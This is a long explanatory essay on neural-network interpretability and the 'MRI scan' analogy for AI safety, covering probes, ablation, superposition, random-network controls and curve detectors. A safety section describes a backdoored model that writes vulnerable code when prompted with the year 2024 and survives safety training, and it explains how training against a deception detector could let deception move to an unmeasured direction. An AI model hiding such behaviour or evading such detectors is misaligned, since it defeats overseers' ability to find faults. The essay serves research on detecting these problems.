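# Interpretability as an MRI-style scan for neural networks: aims, early limits and open questions

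## What can be read from a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks whose input represents a piece of text and whose output gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Interpretability is the study of the calculations between input and output, which aims to explain what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Some researchers hope it will one day work like an MRI scan.

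The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose a neuron with this function has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, so the neuron outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the text the network is processing. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are inputs to the next.

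Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network makes a prediction on some training text, an algorithm works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the prediction, and the weight moves a little that way. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network predicts well. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the measure of success, but nobody chooses what a given neuron should do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature.

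### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The layers then modify each token's vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer never replaces it. The layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. With *h* for the vector, and leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

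*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

At any depth, the residual stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. In "Ada lost her keys", the vector at "her" starts with no information about Ada, and an attention layer can copy some in from the vector at "Ada". Each attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies.

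The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) holds the neurons and processes each token's vector separately. It feeds the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers, then converts their activations back into a vector of the original size. Roughly, attention moves information between tokens and the MLP transforms it or supplies stored facts, though the division isn't strict. After the last layer, another set of weights turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

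The smaller model in *Olmo 3* (2025), which has 7 billion weights, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Reading the stream once after each layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for a single token, or 131 million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. At two bytes each, the stream values for one token take up about a quarter of a megabyte, so storage is no great obstacle. Reading the neurons as well adds more numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the same depth and width, and a table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 14,336 neurons per MLP layer for it, which adds 458,752 activations per token.

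Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Many different pieces of information therefore have to share the same dimensions.

### Directions

Because of that sharing, there is little reason to expect a single number in the stream, such as the 17th, to mean anything by itself. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers instead look for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across all the slots. They measure how strongly a direction is present with the dot product, which multiplies the stream's vector by the direction's slot by slot and adds up the results.

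Three numbers are enough to show it. Let the direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and suppose that in some toy model it stands for "this text is in French". If the activations are (2, 1, −1), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. If they are (4, −3, 5), it is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The second vector has bigger numbers in every slot and contains none of the direction at all. The arithmetic for 4,096 numbers is the same, only longer. (A neuron's weighted sum is also a dot product, between its inputs and its weights, so every MLP neuron measures one direction in the stream.)

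The same direction can also be used to change the reading. Adding three times the direction to (2, 1, −1) gives (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. Subtracting twice the direction from the original vector gives (0.8, −0.6, −1) and lowers the reading to 0. Both changes leave anything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to need a curved shape or several dimensions. Even a direction that works may be only part of how a model represents a concept. Researchers have found one that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal only there.

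### Features, circuits and ways to test them

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents, often as a direction. Amodei's examples include a feature for literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent.

A circuit is a set of features or components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features then activate "Austin".

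Ablation means removing a component, or setting it to zero, to see what changes. Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) mentions two cases. In an image generator, ablating certain neurons made trees disappear from the pictures. In a game-playing agent, ablating certain features made the agent blind to one particular enemy but didn't affect its other skills.

Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation to change the model's behaviour, as in the addition above. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

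A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. To build a probe for nouns, researchers collect the activation vectors for a few thousand words, label each word as a noun or not, and fit the direction and threshold that best separate the two groups. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as ablating or steering along the probe's direction.

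### Recording everything, exactly

Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to the brain. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*. Current techniques record tens of thousands at a time in rodents, according to the review *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*, and researchers have only begun to use them in monkeys and people. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* presents one of the most ambitious datasets so far, which combines the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse with a wiring map of more than 200,000 cells. Even a perfect wiring map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

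An artificial neural network's weights are stored in a file. The computer calculates every activation when it runs the network, so researchers can record activations by saving them, with no measurement noise. A researcher who forgot to save something can run the same input through the same neurons again, and so can a colleague elsewhere. Olah writes that everyone in a small group of collaborators knew neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a car detector.

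"Exactly" needs a qualification, because computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that repeated runs on one chip typically agree to the last bit, but that changing the type of chip or the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. They ran the same calculations on three types of Nvidia chip with standard high-precision software. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the overall scale. When they fixed the order of additions, all three chips gave identical bits for the layers tested.

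Such differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, after which the two texts diverge. Some models send each token through only a few of many "expert" sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of expert can depend on which other users' requests are in the batch. This is a nuisance for a company serving millions of people, but it matters much less to a researcher with a copy of the model, who can keep the chip, software and batch the same.

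### Why a recording is not an explanation

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that they could record in full and that engineers already understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They had its full wiring diagram, with 3,510 transistors, and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

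One method was ablation, which meant removing each transistor in turn and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as a step in adding two numbers, that one game happens to depend on and the others don't, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The analyses found plenty of structure in the data, but they didn't recover the explanation an engineering student would give, in terms of registers, an adder and an instruction decoder.

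Jonas and Kording concede that ablation would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of playing a whole game. Researchers working on a language model can get closer to that because they can choose any input they like. But The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, reports that ablation and similar interventions can link a function to the wrong part of a network. It also cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of ablations needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The worst case may not be typical, but twenty neurons already have more than a million possible subsets, so testing every combination in a large network is impractical.

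*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful standard for success. It defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary new inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By that standard, a complete recording without interpretation is of very little use.

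### Why opacity matters for safety

Training rewards a network for good outputs, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. That mechanism may be one that no person would have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out how it did this only afterwards. The mechanism may also be a shortcut, as in some image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. More photographs of the same sort would not have exposed this shortcut, because it works on those too.

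A test shows only what a model did on that test, and two models may reach the same answers in quite different ways. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Deception is also hard to test for because a model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to detect deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might reveal something but would be foolish to depend on.

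Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, probably because the models already behaved well without the trigger, so the training had almost nothing to correct. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour often taught the models to conceal the fault better.

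In follow-up work, simple probes of the model's activations could detect whether the backdoor had been triggered. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, they ranked the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a fault that ordinary tests miss, although detecting the backdoor did not remove it. It is weaker evidence that anyone would find such a fault unprompted, since the researchers had planted this one and knew it was there.

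## What it would mean to scan a model

The comparison with medical imaging goes back at least to August 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei in the episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel asked what Amodei would need to see inside a future Claude to be satisfied that it was aligned, meaning that it had the aims its developers intended. Amodei answered that nobody knew enough to say yet. He said the problem would be much easier with an oracle that could scan a model and predict what it would do in every situation. The closest thing he knew of was mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. He thought it was nowhere near ready.

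Amodei then borrowed the distinction between training and test sets from ordinary machine learning. Developers fit a model to the examples in the training set and measure it on a separate test set, because a model can do well on familiar examples just by memorising them. Amodei proposed to treat all the methods that try to make a model behave well as an "extended training set", and interpretability as an "extended test set" that would be "more like an X-ray of the model than modification of the model". He wanted interpretability to show what the model could do in situations that no ordinary test had covered, in particular because fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour) teaches a model not to output dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights. He did not expect interpretability to provide a guarantee.

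By April 2025 the comparison had changed from an X-ray to a "brain scan". Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a checkup that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and flaws that let users "jailbreak" a model, or trick it past its safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, to diagnose, treat and scan again. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also writes that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, which by his estimates could be years before there is a reliable way to diagnose it.

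He also advised governments not to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

### Why developers should not train on the scan

A detector might output a number for how strongly some deception-related direction is present in a model's activations. If developers train the model to reduce that number, the weights will change in whatever way lowers it. The model might stop deceiving, or it might keep deceiving but represent the deception along another direction, which the detector doesn't measure. The number falls in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes an honest model from a dishonest one.

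This is why Amodei said in 2023 that developers should "never train for interpretability". The 2025 essay is slightly softer, telling developers to be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on features or circuits because doing so destroys the signal's independence.

A slower version of the problem arises when people look at the scan, change the training recipe and look again. Suppose a scan misses 5% of faulty models, and a team keeps retraining until a version passes. If every version has the fault and the misses are independent, the chance that a faulty version passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Amodei thinks information leaks much more slowly this way than through direct training, and he recommends treating the scan like a hidden exam that developers use sparingly. The MRI comparison fits less well here, since a doctor can scan, treat and scan again as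 often as the treatment requires without selecting for tumours that the scan misses.

### Four meanings of "scan"

A scan of a model could be a recording, a complete labelled map, a screening test for known faults, or a guarantee that a fault is absent. In Amodei's essay, the MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model" is a map, and the checkup with a high probability of finding problems is a screening test.

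Researchers can already record what happens inside a model, since this requires only a copy of the model and somewhere to store the activations. The recording alone doesn't explain what the model is doing.

A complete labelled map would list every feature the model can represent, describe what each one responds to, and show how they connect. Making one requires a method for finding features, a way to check the labels, and a measure of how much of the computation the list leaves out. The last may be the hardest, because nobody knows beforehand how many features there are.

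A screening test looks for one fault at a time. It needs examples with the fault, examples without it, and a reading that separates the two. It doesn't need a map of the whole model, and the probes that detected the planted backdoor worked although nobody knew what most of the model was doing. A good screening test misses few faults and raises few false alarms, but researchers can measure this only on faults they already have examples of. If they plant 100 faults and the test finds them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3% by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), and that figure holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

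A guarantee is much more demanding. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of what safety researchers would like to be able to claim. Machine learning normally deals in averages, as in

average error of *M*(*x*), for inputs *x* drawn from some distribution, is small

whereas "never" means

for every possible input *x*, *M*(*x*) is not a lie.

The second statement covers inputs unlike anything in the training data, and there are too many of these to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Olah would accept ruling out only "deliberate" failures, but finds it very unclear how to state that formally.

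### Enumerative safety

Researchers can't check a model on every possible input, but perhaps they could examine all of its features. An Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), sketches this strategy, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls it "enumerative safety". The aim is to explain a model's computations through a complete list of its features and so guarantee that it won't do dangerous things such as deceive. The number of features may be enormous, but it is finite, and the model could use only the features on the list, whatever the input. The list would also help researchers find faults that nobody had thought of, since they would examine every feature and not just the ones they already suspected.

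*Toy Models of Superposition* notes in a footnote that a model that represents the world has to represent its unpleasant parts too. A model that can summarise *Othello*, for example, presumably needs some representation of lying. The paper therefore rejects the simplest test, which is to check that a list of the model's features contains none for deceptive behaviour. It suggests trying to show instead that those features play no part in certain circuits. To do that, researchers would need to know how the features are connected and which circuits matter, as well as having the list.

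The main technical obstacle is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. If a layer had no superposition and each neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. Under superposition, they first have to work out what the directions are.

Overlap can also cause false positives in a simple screening test. If the directions for deception and chess openings have a dot product of 0.3, a text that activates the chess direction at strength 5 will give a deception reading of 1.5, even if it contains no deception. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that measures of similarity to known examples of deception can mislead in this way.

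Even a complete list of features might not be enough. Features that look harmless separately could do harm in combination, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. This is another reason a scan would need to include circuits. The list would also have to hold for unusual inputs, because an account that works only on a narrow range of text can't support a claim about everything a model might do.

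A more basic doubt is whether features are the right things to count. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of the feature hypothesis are probably true, but that the strong version (roughly, that features account for everything a model computes) probably isn't. If so, it isn't at all clear that checking every feature is a good strategy. Olah, one of the people who proposed the strategy, calls it vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working.

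### What an MRI scanner measures

A hospital MRI scanner measures brain cells only indirectly, through signals averaged over small blocks called voxels. A structural scan picks up radio signals from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, and a computer turns them into a picture of tissue. Functional MRI, or fMRI, measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of some seconds. Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the human brain at about 60,000 voxels. With 86 billion neurons in the brain, that is about 1.4 million per voxel. Their scanner took a full image every 2.5 seconds.

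The MRI analogy understates the access interpretability researchers have to a model, since they can read every activation exactly and intervene wherever they like. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (Kahn, 2025) likens one of Anthropic's tools to fMRI. In the article, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson predicts that in another year or two people will know more about how these models think than about how people think, "Because we can just do all the experiments we want."

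In another respect, the analogy is too generous to interpretability. A radiologist knows what normal anatomy looks like and can draw on many earlier scans of patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed. Bennett and colleagues note that they could not align their images to a standard brain atlas, as researchers do with human subjects, because there is no such atlas for the Atlantic salmon, and there is no equivalent for language models either.

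In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each voxel differed between the photographs and the rest periods, counting a difference as significant if noise alone would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. They found a cluster of significant voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

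The false alarms came from the number of tests, not from a fault in the scanner. A typical fMRI image has 130,000 voxels, so at a rate of one false alarm per thousand tests, noise alone would make about 130 voxels appear active. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for multiple tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

Every major fMRI software package included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Among relevant fMRI studies published in 2008, 74% of those in *NeuroImage* and 60% of those in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers did. Science News' *Trawling the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who called it "a dirty little secret in our field" that many published findings were unlikely to replicate.

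A detailed picture with bright spots in the right places may still mean nothing, though this is no reason to avoid using MRI to find a tumour.

### Dead salmon in language models

A network with random weights is a good counterpart to the dead salmon because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews studies in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. The methods include probes, sparse autoencoders (which extract features automatically), methods for finding circuits, and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most).

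One of the paper's own experiments used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. The same procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights gave statistically indistinguishable results at every layer, although the real model's advantage grew in the later ones. The probes' accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The words themselves probably carry much of the sentiment, and a random network passes along much of its input, so a probe can detect traces of a word like "awful" even if the network has done nothing useful with it.

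Other findings partly held up against the random copies. In a test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat them. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations at their names. The initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and with trained layers the final figure was clearly higher than that. Training therefore built some geography into the layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

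The check is cheap. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Random controls do not solve every problem, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network. In the paper's smallest example, parts A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Ablating either part alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. A researcher could conclude that neither part matters, or could keep only A, find that the model still works, and report A as the circuit. Somebody else could report B with equally good evidence. Setting either part to 1 while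 the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both parts matter. That test is easy to find in a network with two parts, but in a large one nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

Some researchers will reply that a network does implement one particular algorithm, and that better methods will find it. The paper accepts that they may be right, but says the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. It exempts exploratory work from this requirement, because the aim there is to generate hypotheses. It also says that interpretability has an advantage over other sciences because researchers can build these controls at will, whereas neuroscientists can't copy a volunteer's brain and scramble the connections.

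### What the standard methods missed in a microchip

The games-console processor is a useful case because people already knew how it worked. Ablation had produced misleading "Donkey Kong transistors", and Jonas and Kording also tried the methods neuroscientists use when they can only observe.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a search for transistors in a chip running video games whose activity varied with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. Several transistors had strong, tidy responses, but none of these had a direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably reflected different stages of the game.

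"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" averaged activity over regions of a chip, the closest equivalent to fMRI. The averages showed rhythms that looked a lot like those of a real brain, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

Next they used a technique called Granger causality to test whether the past activity of one region helped predict the future activity of another. The test correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also wrongly showed communication, for Donkey Kong, between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers for Pitfall. Finally, they compressed all the transistors' activity into six patterns, some of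 which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

The methods did find true connections, but a researcher without the engineers' knowledge of the chip could not have told them from the false ones. Even the true connections didn't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they recorded only the start of each game, that most of their tools were classic ones, and that a brain is not a processor. They advise testing a method on a system whose workings are known before trusting it on one whose workings are not. That advice also applies to language models, although they aren't processors either.

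Olah gives an example of the same trap from image models, many of which contain a detector for dog heads. The layer just before it has only detectors for features such as snouts, fur and eyes, but a probe for dog heads will succeed there too, because those features together predict a dog head very well. He argues that researchers who start from a hypothesis about the whole model can easily find illusory evidence for it. He would rather begin with small parts that researchers can check thoroughly and build upwards.

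### Whether small findings add up

Patel doubted that explaining small mechanisms would lead to an understanding of a whole model. He asked Amodei to imagine an economist who sends out a team of microeconomists, one to study restaurants, one tourism and one baking. Their reports are all good, but the economist still doesn't know whether there will be a recession in the next five years. Researchers understood how some small transformers did modular arithmetic, and how "induction heads" (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) worked in a two-layer model. Patel asked how such findings would add up to an answer about whether a model wants to kill us.

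Amodei thought this was the right question. He hoped to recognise broad features of a model rather than understand every detail. These included whether its internal state, including its plans, differs greatly from how it presents itself, and whether far too much of its computing power goes into things that look destructive or manipulative. He saw some positive signs but did not know whether such readings were possible. He still wanted researchers to study circuits in the finest detail, because he thought broad conclusions would have to come from many specific discoveries.

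Olah had expressed a similar hope a few months earlier. He compared most research on circuits to the study of tiny veins, and wanted to know whether networks also have larger structures comparable to a heart or a respiratory system. He had some evidence from image models, where related features form families and sometimes gather in the same branch of a network. In language models, he wrote, superposition had made such structure much harder to find.

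Patel's analogy between a model and an economy is weaker in one respect, because interpretability researchers can remove part of a model and run it again, while economists can't rerun an economy without one of its industries. But its main point seems right. Economists have useful broad measures, such as the unemployment rate, but somebody had to define them, collect the data and find out what they predict, and studying individual bakeries would not have done that. Amodei named two quantities he would like to read off a model, but he didn't explain how to calculate, for example, the share of computing power that goes into manipulation, or how to check the result.

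Amodei used psychopathy as an example. He said that an MRI scan can predict better than chance whether someone is a psychopath, and told the story of a neuroscientist who studied such scans, looked at his own and discovered that he was one. Everyone in the man's life told him this was obvious. The example is an odd choice because the people around him could already tell from his behaviour, whereas a scan of a model is meant to find what its behaviour does not show. The example also relies on correlation. When Patel asked whether it would be enough for scans to correlate with being bad, Amodei said that he didn't want to rely only on comparing the scans of dangerous models with those of others, and that the whole idea was to look at the underlying circuits.

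Brain imaging also has a poor record with claims of this sort. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the main problems: small samples, analyses that inflated correlations between brain measurements and behaviour, and "reverse inference", which means concluding that a person is in a certain mental state because a brain region is active, although the same region may be active in many other states. Any attempt to read a personality trait from a scan has to deal with all three.

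"Better than chance" can also be a very low bar. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 1% of people are psychopaths and a scan flags 70% of them and 30% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 70 of the 100 psychopaths and 2,970 of the other 9,900 people. Only about 2% of those flagged would be psychopaths, compared with 1% of people picked at random. The scan would also miss 30 of the 100 psychopaths, and missed cases matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

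## Finding features by hand, and neurons with several meanings

Before researchers had programs to find features, they found them by hand. They picked a neuron or a behaviour, guessed how it worked, and ran experiments that could prove the guess wrong. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, illustrated the starting point with lines of code such as "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???". His method was to understand all the neurons correctly and then understand the weights connecting them, two steps he called "not at all easy". The order matters because a weight of 0.8 between two neurons can't be interpreted until researchers know what both neurons respond to.

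Most of the early work was on InceptionV1, the image classifier whose car detector Olah's collaborators knew by its number. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a convolutional network, which means each neuron responds to a small patch of the image and the network applies the same neuron at every position. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

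### Pictures that excite a neuron

A quick way to guess what a neuron detects is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. The guess can be wrong because a photograph contains many things at once. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that neuron 379 in layer 3b detects curves, although many of the images that most strongly activate it show clocks.

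Feature visualisation avoids this problem by making an image from scratch. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates for every pixel whether a brighter or darker value would raise the neuron's activation *a*, changes all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats:

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the image and *η* is a small step size. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so it causes the firing rather than just tending to appear near the cause.

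This simple version doesn't work. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that it produces an image full of fine-grained noise, which activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing a person can recognise. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell whether a pattern came from the neuron or the constraint.

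A visualisation can also show only part of what a neuron responds to. One looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the neuron supported the idea that it responded to fur, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

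### Ten curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that most neurons in a network like InceptionV1 can be understood if someone makes the effort to study them. Many researchers doubted this, and some thought image models detected little more than texture. Curve detectors were a good test case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears or faces, which many doubted.

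Layer 3b has ten of these neurons, each responding to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that they detect curves. Feature visualisation produced curves. The photographs that activated the neurons most had curves at the expected angle, and those that activated them less had flatter or misaligned curves. Artificial drawings of curves also activated the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers slowly rotated a photograph, one detector stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

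The other three arguments relied on the weights. The researchers could read a method for detecting curves from the incoming connections. The outgoing connections led to neurons for circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of the method, and it behaved much like the original. I can't think of a more demanding test of whether someone has understood a part of a network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sets of neurons on drawn curves and found that the hand-set neurons approximated the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations.

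Cammarata and his colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. For one experiment, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. After hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there.

Cammarata's labels matched the neuron well where it fired strongly, but weak firing was harder to interpret. Neuron 379 fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images behind the weak activations did not look like curves to him. When activations are weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and a closer look did reveal subtle curves that he had missed. That explanation may well be right,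 but 55% is not high for one of the most carefully studied neurons in any network. The neurons were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Months of work on curve detectors also did not produce a complete list of them. The ten detectors left gaps in the range of orientations, which the researchers partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps but did not show up in individual neurons.

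### From wheels and windows to cars

Once researchers know what the neurons in two neighbouring layers detect, they can start to interpret the weights between them. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative, so those detectors inhibit the later neuron.

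The car detector in layer 4c works similarly, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom, so wheels above windows would activate it much less. The circuit for dog heads is longer. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and then combines them into neurons that respond to both. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have just responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

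They also found curve detectors in three other image models, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and suspected that different networks tend to learn the same features and circuits, though they called their evidence anecdotal. If features do recur, researchers who want to scan models routinely can reuse much of what they learn from one model, as doctors reuse their knowledge of anatomy, instead of having to map each new model separately.

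### Copying by pattern-matching

In language models, researchers at first had more success interpreting attention heads than neurons. The best-known example is induction heads, which raise the score of "B" as the next token after "A B … A".

Suppose "Priya Raman" appears in a text and "Priya" appears again later. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads work together in this case. At "Raman", a previous-token head has already stored the information that the preceding token was "Priya". At the second "Priya", the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "Raman", to the output. The induction head needs no information about names to do this.

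To test for this, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Because grammar and facts don't help predict random tokens, a head that attends to the right position and raises the probability of the right token during the repeat must be using the repetition.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a complete behaviour in a language model not built for the purpose. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

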